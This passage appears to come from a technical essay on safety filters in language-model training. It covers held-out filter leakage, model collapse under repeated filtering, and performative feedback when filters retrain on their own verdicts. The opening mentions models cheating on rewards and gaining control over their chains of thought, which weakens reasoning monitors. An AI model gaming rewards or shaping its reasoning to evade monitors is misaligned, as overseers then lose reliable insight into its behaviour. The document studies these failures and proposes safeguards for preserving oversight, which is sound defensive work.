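Most monitors also got slightly worse when no monitor was in the reward, probably because the model was cheating more and its outputs had changed. Ordinary training may weaken chain-of-thought monitors in other ways. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over the content of its reasoning. Models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI calls measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

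Tests for such changes may not exist until after a model is released. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its reasoning, but the benchmark that measures this control didn't exist when the model came out.

### How a held-out filter leaks into training

Developers can also train on a held-out filter's verdicts indirectly, without noticing.

**Shared training data.** Two filters that learned from the same labels are likely to share the errors in those labels, so a model that learns to exploit one filter's errors may also evade the other. The held-out filter may also have selected some of the model's training data. *ThinkSafe*, for instance, used Llama Guard 3 to choose its examples, so a team that fine-tunes on those examples can't treat Llama Guard 3 as held out. The same problem arises when a company fine-tunes a model on past conversations after a filter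 has removed the ones it rejected.

**Choosing checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Suppose a team has 20 equally harmful checkpoints, and the held-out filter rejects 1% of their answers on average. In a test of 2,000 answers per checkpoint, the filter will reject about 20 from a typical checkpoint, but the lowest count will be about 12 by chance. If the team picks that checkpoint and reports its rate of 0.6%, the reported rate will be too low. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts corrects this error.

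New prompts don't help if the checkpoints produce different kinds of harm. Suppose one checkpoint gives 30 harmful answers and the filter catches 27, while another gives 60, mostly of a kind the filter misses, and the filter catches 12. The second looks better on any set of similar prompts, although it gives twice as many harmful answers. To find the difference, people have to read a random sample of the answers the filter accepted from both checkpoints.

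Developers who see a bad result usually change something and train again. Suppose that out of 100 possible runs, 60 would produce a safe model, 36 a harmful model that the held-out filter detects, and 4 a harmful model that it misses. If the team discards every run that fails the filter, 4 of the 64 that pass are harmful. Using the filter to stop bad runs is worthwhile here because it cuts the chance of releasing a harmful model from 40% to about 6%.

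Now suppose that only 5 runs in 100 would be safe, 91 would fail, and 4 would again have hidden harm. Then 4 of the 9 runs that pass, or 44%, are harmful. A pass after a dozen failures is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. It is weaker still if the developers made each change in response to the particular outputs that the filter rejected, because they are then adjusting the model to pass the filter, as a reward would do automatically.

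This makes it hard to decide how often to check the held-out monitors. In the held-out monitor experiments, monitors tended to degrade gradually, so a few checks during a run could catch the problem before the end. But each time developers adjust training in response to a check, they also tune the model to the monitor.

### Reserving a filter and recording its use

Developers can limit these leaks by deciding before training starts how they will use a held-out filter, and by recording how they actually use it.

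1. **Choose the filter before training.** It should come from a different base model and different labels from the training filter, and a human audit should show how well it detects each kind of harm. People should also check how far its errors overlap with the training filter's. Developers should search the model's training data for examples that the held-out filter selected or labelled.

2. **Write down the permitted uses.** The team should set the dates of any checks and the result that would stop the run. It should also decide who may see individual verdicts. The people who tune the run may need only a pass or a fail.

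3. **Block access from the training code.** The held-out filter should run under a separate account that the reward function and data-selection scripts can't reach. An automated test should confirm this at the start of each run and after every change to the code. If the developers want to reserve chains of thought, the same test should check that no reward model receives them.

4. **Log every use.** Each entry should give the date, the model and filter versions, the prompts, the threshold and the result, who saw it, and what they changed afterwards. Failed and abandoned runs belong in the log too, since a later pass can't be interpreted without them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and this log could form part of it.

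5. **Check the filter against people again.** At the planned checks and at the end, people should label random samples of what the filter accepted and rejected. If the scores have shifted but still separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, developers can set a new threshold on these labels and test it on a second labelled sample. If separation has fallen, a lower rejection rate is no longer evidence that the model is safer.

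6. **Retire the filter once it has shaped the model.** The table shows how much each use costs.

| Use of the filter's results | Status afterwards |
|---|---|
| One final check, with no changes to the model | Still held out |
| Stopping a run at a limit set in advance | Mostly held out, if the log counts every failed run |
| Choosing between checkpoints or settings | Partly used; the chosen model needs a new human audit |
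| Selecting examples, forming preference pairs or setting a reward | A training filter from then on |

If the held-out filter reveals a serious fault, developers can first try to correct it with new human-labelled examples or by fixing the task that rewards it. They should log this as a use of the filter, because its verdicts determined what they corrected. If the correction fails and they need the filter's verdicts for training, they should have an audited replacement ready before they start.

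## Repeating the training with an unchanged filter

Developers often run several rounds with the same filter, and errors can build up from one round to the next. Each training set is a finite sample of what the model can write, so rare outputs drop out by chance. The filter's errors, however, push the model in the same direction every round.

### How rare outputs disappear

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers about medicines warns of a particular drug interaction. Developers sample 1,000 answers and train the next model only on those. The chance that none contains the warning is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, a model that reproduces its training data exactly will never give the warning again, and neither will any later model, because no sample can contain an output with zero probability. A kind of answer that makes up 1% of the model's output has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of disappearing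 in the same round.

Common kinds of output disappear too, but much more slowly, until only one is left. One measure of variety is the chance that two randomly chosen outputs are of different kinds. With M samples per round, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each round, so with 1,000 samples it takes about 690 rounds to halve.

This loss of quality or variety from repeatedly training models on generated data is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. Early on, the model loses rare outputs. Later, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and usually vary much less. The paper attributes collapse mainly to sampling error. Collapse can be worse when the model can't represent the data exactly or when training doesn't find the best fit.

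The best-known experiment in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue short passages from them, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

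The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because the model was tiny by current standards, no filter checked its outputs, and the researchers generated text by searching for probable continuations, which favours stock phrases. Taori and Hashimoto had already seen far more drift with that kind of search than with ordinary sampling.

### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues' harsher test threw away the original text after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep it, along with the generated data from every round. They worked out the answer for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If E is the first model's expected squared error, the error after n rounds is

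- n · E if each round's data replace the previous data
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E if the data accumulate

After ten rounds, the squared error is 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. In the second case, round i supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds 1/i² times the original squared error. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original, however many rounds there are.

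Language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters behaved similarly on a collection of children's stories. Their error rose when new data replaced old data, and stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. For a generator of face images, accumulation only slowed the rise in error, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Whether those faces count as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, so they concluded from the same figure that accumulation avoids collapse.

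Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models trained on the web will lose some rare material but won't fail catastrophically, since real data stays available. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so this isn't a neutral verdict on the dispute. Their optimism doesn't automatically apply to safety training, because a team that fine-tunes only on the latest accepted outputs replaces its data every round, which is the setting they dismiss as unrealistic for the web. The definition that matters most here is the loss of rare outputs, because a model can stop giving an unusual but important warning while its average error improves.

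### What a filter changes

If the set of possible answers were fixed and the model learned perfectly, repeating the training with the same accept-or-reject filter would change nothing. In the earlier example of selection, the model writes only answers that the filter accepts after one round. Real models keep changing because each one writes new variations on what it has learned, and the filter selects among those.

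Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this process for linear regression. The correct answer to an input x is x·θ\* plus some noise, where θ\* is a list of weights that the model has to learn. The filter has its own belief about those weights, θc, and accepts an answer y if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the input and σc is an allowance for noise. A smaller r makes the filter stricter. The filter's bias is the distance between θc and θ\*. Developers fit the first model to human data. In each round, the current model generates answers, and the next model is trained only on those the filter accepts.

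Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

error = sampling variance + remaining variance + squared bias

The sampling variance comes from the newly generated data and shrinks as the number of accepted answers grows. The remaining variance is the part of the first model's estimation error that is left after the filter discards some of the worst answers. The squared bias comes from the filter's error. A round improves the model if the filter removes more variance than it adds in squared bias.

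The simplest version has a single number to learn. Suppose 100 human measurements with a standard deviation of 1 give a first estimate with an expected squared error of 0.010. The filter accepts anything within 1 of its own centre, and the developers generate so much data that sampling variance is negligible. The formulas then give these squared errors:

| Distance of the filter's centre from the truth | After one round | After many rounds |
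|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.040 |

With the middle filter, the first round removes about 40% of the error and later rounds put it all back.

### Convergence to the filter's beliefs

The last column follows from Yi and colleagues' main theorem. If θₖ is the estimate after k rounds, there is a constant ρ below 1 such that

E‖θₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θc‖² + sampling noise

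The formula does not include the true value, θ\*. If the number of accepted answers per round grows without limit, the noise term goes to zero and the model converges to θc, the filter's estimate.

Suppose the truth is 0, the filter's centre is 1 and the model's estimate starts at −0.5. If there is no noise and each round multiplies the estimate's distance from the centre by 0.8, the estimate after k rounds is 1 − 1.5 · 0.8ᵏ.

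| Round | Estimate | Distance from the filter's centre | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The error falls for two rounds, then rises, and by the fifth round the model is slightly worse than when it started. The filter's acceptance rate goes up throughout, because it depends only on the distance from the filter's centre. A team that watched only this rate would think the model was steadily improving. The error falls at first only because the truth happens to lie between the starting point and the filter's centre. A model that started at 0.3 would have got worse from the first round.

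A stricter filter brings the model to the same end point faster. In the one-number version, each round cuts the remaining distance by at least 71% if the filter accepts outputs within one standard deviation of its centre, and by at least 23% if it accepts outputs within two. Making a biased filter stricter therefore makes the model adopt the filter's mistakes sooner.

A stricter filter can make the next model worse even if the filter has access to the truth. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, assume such a filter and find that, when developers update only some of the model's weights, tightening the threshold first lowers the error and then raises it. The error rises partly because fewer answers pass, which leaves less data for training the next model. They also find that some randomness in the generated answers helps. If the answers vary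 little compared with the model's errors, the filter mostly accepts those the model already gets right.

*Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the number of accepted answers stays constant from round to round, random noise has a substantial chance of keeping the model from reaching the highest reward, while a growing number lets the model reach it. Increasing the number over time also worked better in the paper's tests on mathematical reasoning. The paper aims to maximize the reward, though, and if the reward came from a biased safety filter, more data per round would make the model reproduce the bias more precisely.

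### Filters with only one limit

Yi and colleagues' filter rejects answers on both sides of its centre. A safety filter usually has a single limit, such as a harm score of 0.5, and accepts everything below it. For the one-number version, Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate never settles under a single-limit filter and keeps moving away from the limit.

However, the steps soon become very small. An estimate at the limit moves by 0.8 standard deviations in one round, while one two standard deviations clear of it moves by only 0.06. A language model might similarly become more cautious or bland each round, well after its answers are safe enough. Filter-only training rewarded a similar shift in the model that ended up refusing almost everything, though reinforcement learning pushed that model much harder.

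### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The filter, a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the 10% of images that looked most real. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The best retrained generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Quality fell severely when they retrained without the filter.

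Much of the improvement probably came from the filter's training on all 60,000 real images, which let each round pass on some information that the generator lacked. With filters trained on fewer real images, the generator plateaued early or got worse. When the generator was also initially trained on all 60,000 images, the filter prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID.

A second measure, the generator's error on real test images, showed the later reversal that the theory predicts. In 50-round runs, the error fell for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then rose, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. Over the same period, the digits kept getting sharper as measured by FID, and sharpness is the quality the filter selected for. Using more images per round sped up the early gains, but all the runs ended with similar results.

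The other test used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarize news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote summaries of the training articles, and the researchers retrained it on the 12.5% that shared the most words with the human-written summaries. Its scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while scores without the filter fluctuated around their starting point.

This filter compared each summary with a human one, which served as the correct answer. A safety filter has no such reference for a new output, and its errors come from its own training. The experiment supports the claim that repeated filtering can help when the filter is good, but it can't show how soon a biased safety filter would start to do harm.

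*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that filtering "does not eliminate collapse so much as relocate it", with the training data converging towards what the filter favors. It suggests measuring the gap between the filter's verdicts and the truth on a held-out set of adversarial cases. This is useful, but the set will reveal only the kinds of error that someone thought to include.

### Repeated selection by score

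Selection by score adds a steady pressure that plain verdicts lack. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop in which the model writes K outputs and someone picks one, with a probability proportional to eʳ, where r is its reward. If K is large, then after t rounds the probability of output x is

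pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x))

This is the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t, so each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Ten rounds of this selection would match β = 0.1, at which harmful advice made up 80.3% of the answers in the earlier KL penalty example.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected reward keeps rising towards its maximum while differences in reward between outputs disappear. At least with unlimited samples, outputs that tie for the top reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, so plain verdicts preserve more variety than scores do.

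They also ran the loop on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 images. In each round their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability a classifier gave to an image showing an aeroplane, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward didn't single out any class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the mix of classes became more and more uneven. A safety filter that is more confident about short answers, or answers in English, could have the same effect.

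Mixing real images into every round kept the classes roughly even, and the reward still rose before levelling off. In this test two thirds of the training data were real.

A short calculation shows why a fixed share of reference data helps. Let s be the share of selected outputs in the training data, with the rest coming from the reference data on which the loop started. Choosing one output out of K can make any output at most K times as probable. If R is the largest factor by which any output has become more common than in the reference data, the next round can't raise it above (1 − s) + s · K · R. Starting from R = 1, it therefore stays below

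R = (1 − s) / (1 − sK), provided that s is less than 1/K

If each selected output is chosen from four candidates and selected outputs make up 10% of the training data, no type of output can become more than 1.5 times as common as it is in the reference data. The limit rises to 4 times at a 20% share, and there is no limit at 25%. These are worst cases, and a filter that accepts 97% of outputs changes the mix of outputs much less than choosing one in four does.

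### Why keeping old data may not be enough

Accumulating data protects less than keeping a fixed share of original data, because the original data make up less of the total each round. If every round adds as much data as the original set contained, the original data make up 10% of the total after nine rounds.

To derive their bound, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also assumed that nobody selected the generated data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, add selection to a similar model. In each round, they keep the outputs closest to a target that comes from a narrow or biased set of examples, such as one hospital's records. Even when they retain all the earlier data, the model's average moves to the target and its variety shrinks to zero, quickly at first and then more slowly, following a power law in the number of rounds.

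This result comes partly from Qiao and colleagues' selection method, which always keeps a fixed fraction of the current outputs and so discards some even after every output has become acceptable. A fixed threshold discards fewer outputs as the model improves. Developers who keep the best-scoring 10% of answers in every round are therefore much closer to Qiao and colleagues' setting than those who keep everything the filter accepts.

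### The case for filtering again

Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, argues for repeatedly filtering a model's pretraining text. Developers would train a model on a collection of documents, have it score each document against a written policy, remove those that score badly and train a new model on the rest. The new model would then filter the collection again. Because this loop adds no generated text, it avoids one source of model collapse.

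The process must eventually stop, because it only removes documents and the collection is finite. At that point the model accepts everything it was trained on. If each pass removes a share p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Young doesn't expect p to stay constant, but points out that if a first pass caught 80% of the harmful documents and a second caught half of the rest, together they would remove 90%.

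The formula requires each pass to find harm that the previous one missed, which an unchanged filter can't do. In the running example, a filter that caught 90% of the remaining harm on each pass would reduce the 200 missed outputs to 20 and then to 2. Running the same filter again would leave all 200. Young's proposal therefore depends on the newly trained model being better at spotting the missed documents, or at least making different errors. But the model may instead learn from its training data that those documents are normal.

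Repetition also increases the number of false rejects. If each pass wrongly removed a new 1% of the harmless documents, five passes would remove almost 5%. Young gives a limit on the loss of useful material, but it covers only documents that are both useful and harmful. If 2% of useful documents are also harmful, for instance, removing 90% of the harm loses at most 1.8% of the useful documents. Harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake add to that loss.

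The proposal's main strength is that people can read the result, and checking a random sample of documents is much easier than working out what a model has learned from them. But the audit still needs as many labels as any other search for rare harm. Young acknowledges that individually harmless documents can be dangerous in combination, that a flawed policy will produce a flawed collection, and that the paper includes no experiments. The paper gives good reason to test a second pass, but not yet to rely on one.

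### Running several rounds in practice

Developers should include reference data in every round and keep its share constant. Most of the theory uses real or unfiltered data, but unfiltered outputs from the model in the running example would be 2% harmful. It is better to take a random sample of outputs before filtering and have people remove the harmful answers. The resulting set excludes harmful answers that the filter would miss and keeps harmless ones that it would wrongly reject. The team can reuse this set in later rounds, so most of the labelling only has to be done once.

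Verified examples from earlier rounds are also worth keeping. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that returns to the same base model each round and trains it on all the data verified so far, with a strong labeller supplying the answers. Restarting from the base model stops changes from building up in the weights, but it doesn't remove any errors in the retained data.

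The number of rounds should be small and fixed in advance. Two or three is a reasonable start, because the early rounds bring most of the improvement in both theory and experiments, though no study has established a safe number for safety filters. Going further should require a new human audit showing that the model is still improving, because the filter's acceptance rate can't show this.

The audit will only work if people check groups of outputs separately. If the harmful share of everything the filter accepts rises from 0.21% to 0.30%, an 80% chance of detecting the change requires labeling about 49,000 outputs in each of the two rounds. If the harmful share of accepted medical advice rises from 21% to 30%, about 360 labels per round give the same chance. The developers should therefore decide before the first round which groups to follow among those where the filter is weak, and add a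 smaller random sample of everything else in case a new problem appears.

Variety should be measured separately from quality, because average quality can improve while rare answers disappear. One method is to sample 20 answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, group them by meaning and calculate how often two answers to the same prompt fall into different groups. If this happens less often than it did before the first round of training, the model's answers are narrowing. Safety training is meant to remove some answers, so people should read examples of the missing ones to check whether any should have been kept. The prompts should include unusual requests that need a specific warning or a less common language, since those answers are likely to disappear first.

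If the harmless answers become less varied, developers can select answers within groups instead of across the whole set. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because the digits that were easiest to generate would otherwise have dominated the training data. A safety team can do the same by topic and language, and can accept every answer above a fixed threshold instead of only the highest-scoring ones. If a group has too few accepted answers, the team should add human-written ones, since lowering the threshold for that group would let in more harmful answers.

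## Predicting where the loop settles when the filter learns from its own verdicts

When developers keep the filter fixed, repeated training moves the model towards the filter's judgments. If they also retrain the filter on its own verdicts, both change, and it isn't obvious whether or where they will settle. The theory of performative prediction, applied to a simplified version of this loop, shows that the outcome depends on how many labels people supply and on whether the filter's own labels are scores or accept-or-reject verdicts.

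### Predictions that change their own data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace this source with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that would appear if the bank used a predictor with parameters θ. Retraining means fitting each new predictor to the data that the previous one produced:

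θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A predictor is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any predictor on the data that its use produces. Retraining on that data then returns the same predictor. A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each predictor is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

The stable and optimal forecasts can differ even in very simple cases. One of the paper's examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p when the forecast for heads is p. The stable forecast is 75%, which is also the true probability once someone has made that forecast. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the true probability is then only 77%. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes heads more likely, which makes the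 flips easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning. A safety filter's score could improve in the same way if the model came to write only outputs that are easy to judge.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

ε < γ / β

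- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far they shift for each unit of change in the predictor's parameters.
- γ is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope increases with distance from the minimum.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, meaning how much its slope can change when a data point moves by one unit.

If two predictors' parameters are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the slope changes by at least γ for each unit of distance, the minimum moves by at most (εβ/γ) · d. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting points closer together, so they all end up at the same stable point. Removing more than 90% of the distance to that point takes four rounds with a ratio of 0.5 and 45 rounds with a ratio of 0.95.

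Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5 and always 1 if the forecast is lower. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable point can become intractable as soon as εβ/γ is slightly above 1. In the worst case, it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably can't be done efficiently.

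Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of credit scoring. They took the records of 18,357 people from a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan, and trained a simple classifier on ten features. After each round, every simulated applicant adjusted three of these features to lower their predicted risk: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. Each adjustment was ε times the classifier's weight for that feature.

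Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when ε was large. In the researchers' settings, γ/β was at most 0.027, and 0.01 was the only value of ε they tried that was low enough to meet the condition. They also tested a version that took a single small training step in each round. It never met its own, stricter condition but still converged for small ε, so a loop may settle even if it doesn't meet the condition.

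### Stable but far from optimal

Retraining can converge and still give a poor result. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, study a case where the forecast affects both the average outcome and how much outcomes vary. For example, a forecast of θ might lead to outcomes with a mean of 1 + 0.5θ and a standard deviation of 1 + θ. Retraining sets each new forecast to the mean of the latest outcomes, so it settles at θ = 2, where the mean is also 2.

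| | Stable forecast | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2 | −0.4 |
| Mean outcome | 2 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation of outcomes | 3 | 0.6 |
| Average squared error | 9 | 1.8 |

The stable forecast has five times the error of the best one. In general, the excess error is σ²/(1 − μ)² times the lowest possible error, where μ and σ are the forecast's effects on the mean and the standard deviation. In this example, that is 1/0.25 = 4 times. Retraining can't find the better forecast because it treats the latest data as fixed, without testing how a different forecast would change them. Kabra and Patel show that a penalty on large forecasts can correct this, but calculating the right penalty requires knowing how the data respond to the forecast.

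The stable point can be the worst predictor available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which ε is below γ/β, so retraining reliably converges to that predictor.

Developers can check whether a predictor is stable by training a new one on the current data and seeing whether it does better. This test doesn't show whether the original predictor is optimal, because developers have no data from predictors they haven't deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

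### Two ways a filter changes its own data

In the safety loop, the filter is the predictor. It affects its later training data in two ways:

- **Outputs.** Developers train the model on the filter's verdicts, which changes the outputs that the filter judges in later rounds. The credit simulation had only this kind of feedback, since the applicants changed their features but the record of who had defaulted stayed the same.
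- **Labels.** Developers use the filter's verdicts as labels when they retrain it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, calls it a model feedback loop when a model's training data depend on decisions based on its earlier predictions.

The second effect has no close parallel in lending. A bank's forecast can change whether someone defaults, but the bank then observes what happened. A filter's verdict doesn't change whether a piece of medical advice is harmful, only what the dataset records about it. If the filter supplies every label, the labels always match its verdicts, so any filter, even one that accepts everything, is stable and has zero loss. Stability and low loss can be evidence of a good filter only if some of the labels come from people.

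### How a small share of truth can win

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses retraining when part of the label doesn't depend on the predictor. Suppose people supply a share a of the labels for some kind of output, and the filter's own scores supply the remaining share b. Let the truth be 1 if this kind is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. A filter that minimizes squared error gives each kind its average label, so

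new score = a × truth + b × old score

When the score stops changing, the old and new scores are equal. Calling this final score s and solving s = a × truth + b × s gives

s = a / (1 − b) × truth

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that each round multiplies the distance between the score and its limit by b, so the score converges whenever b is below 1. People and the filter together supply all the labels, so 1 − b equals a and the limit is the truth, however small a is. Hardt gives the example of a website where an item's place in the ranking accounts for 90% of a click and its quality for 10%. Repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

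Hardt's theory also covers cases where b would be above 1. Penalizing large scores with strength δ divides both a and b by 1 + δ, which can make retraining converge. With a safety filter, b can't exceed 1, so this penalty isn't needed and could do damage. If people supply 10% of the labels and δ is 0.2, the score of a harmful kind settles at 0.1 / (1.2 − 0.9) = 0.33. A filter that rejects outputs at 0.5 would never reject this kind, even if people labeled it harmful every time. Hardt points out that retraining generally recovers the ranking of items but not their absolute scores, which a filter with a fixed cut-off depends on.

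The recursion can also predict the limit after only two rounds of retraining. If a kind's score was s₀, then s₁, then s₂,

b = (s₂ − s₁) / (s₁ − s₀), and limit = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) / (1 − b)

Scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.19 give a b of 0.9 and a limit of 1. But small measurement errors can greatly change the predicted limit. If the last score were 0.18, the limit would be 0.5. The method also assumes that the share of human labels stays the same from round to round.

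### An example with 10% human labels

The following illustrative example, which isn't a result from the paper, applies Hardt's recursion to a safety filter. Suppose the filter rejects any output that scores 0.5 or more, but gives a score of 0 to one kind of output that is always harmful. In each round, people correctly label a random 10% of these outputs, the filter labels the other 90%, and the developers retrain the filter on all the labels.

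The filter's labels can be its scores (soft labels) or its accept-or-reject verdicts (hard labels), with 0 for accept and 1 for reject.

| Round | Score with soft labels | Score with hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.1 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.1 |

The filter starts to reject this kind of harm in round seven with soft labels, but never does with hard labels. A score of 0.1 is below the cut-off, so the filter again labels its 90% of the examples as acceptable, and the average label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 in every round. The filter is then performatively stable while still making this error.

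Hard labels can also undo a filter's partial knowledge. If the filter initially scored this kind at 0.3, soft labels would raise the score above 0.5 in the fourth round, while hard labels would lower it to 0.1 in the first.

If no human audit reaches this kind of output, a is 0 and b is 1, so the score stays at 0 under either rule. Hardt finds the same for a language model that trains only on its own outputs, given unlimited data.

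With hard labels, there are two ways to escape the trap. People could label at least half of these outputs, which would bring the score to the cut-off in one round. Or developers could lower the labelling cut-off to 0.1, but then a harmless kind of output that the filter scored at 0.2 would get a "reject" label from the filter every time, and its score would settle at 0.9.

Soft labels avoid the trap but can be very slow:

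| Share of labels from people | Rounds until the score passes 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 1.5% | 46 |

The last row matches the audit in the running example. The score would be about 0.04 after three rounds. It would pass 0.5 by then only if each human label counted about 17 times.

The audit reveals the error much sooner than retraining corrects it. If people label 25 outputs of one kind and find all of them harmful, the developers know in the first round that the filter is wrong about that kind. They can correct its labels directly instead of mixing the audit into the training data and waiting for retraining to fix the filter.

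Keeping every old label makes the correction far slower, because the early labels, which mark this kind as harmless, never leave the pool. Hardt shows that when a language model trains on a growing pool of real and generated data, its error falls only as a power of the number of rounds. If the pool in this example grew the same way, with a first dataset the same size as each later addition, the score would take about 1,500 rounds to pass 0.5 instead of seven. If the developers kept only the human labels and replaced the rest each round with new labels from the latest filter, the score would pass 0.5 in four rounds.

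### When the model stops producing some outputs

Hardt's recursion holds even if the model's outputs change a lot between rounds. If some kind of output becomes ten times as common, or ten times as rare, its average label and the best score for it stay the same. But the theory assumes common support, meaning that every kind of output keeps some chance of appearing. Safety training works against this assumption because it is meant to make some outputs disappear.

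Once the model stops producing a kind of output, the filter learns nothing more about it. A newly trained filter could give it any score without increasing its loss on the current data. A filter that once reliably rejected openly harmful text could lose that ability because the model no longer writes such text. The developers might not notice until a user found a new way to elicit harmful text, or until they used the filter to check a different model.

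With limited data, the filter can stop detecting a kind of output that still appears occasionally. In the running example, people label a random tenth of all outputs, including about 25 of the 250 harmful pieces of medical advice. If training made this advice 100 times rarer, only two or three pieces would remain, and the audit would include none of them about 78% of the time.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, prevented this loss by design in a test. A small classifier, the router, chose between a fast and a slow method of answering mathematics and common-sense questions. For each question, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote five answers, and the method that produced the best one became the label for retraining the router. Each method kept at least a 10% chance of selection on every question, so neither could disappear. At the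 stable point, the router chose the slow method 53% of the time, up from 50% at the start.

Developers wouldn't want a public chatbot to give harmful answers at some minimum rate, but they can get a similar effect by keeping older outputs, including rejected ones, in the filter's training data.

### Assumptions that language models break

Gao and colleagues' router had a convex loss (one with a single lowest point) and weak feedback, and the language model it directed never changed. None of these conditions holds when a filter and a model are trained on each other's results, so the theory can't guarantee where that loop will settle.

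The first difference is the shape of the loss. Neural networks usually have many settings that fit the same data about equally well, so two filters trained on identical labels can disagree about unlabelled outputs. Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that with a convex loss, developers can always find a stable mixture (a set of predictors from which they draw one at random), however strongly the predictors affect the data. But for some non-convex losses, no mixture is even close to stable.

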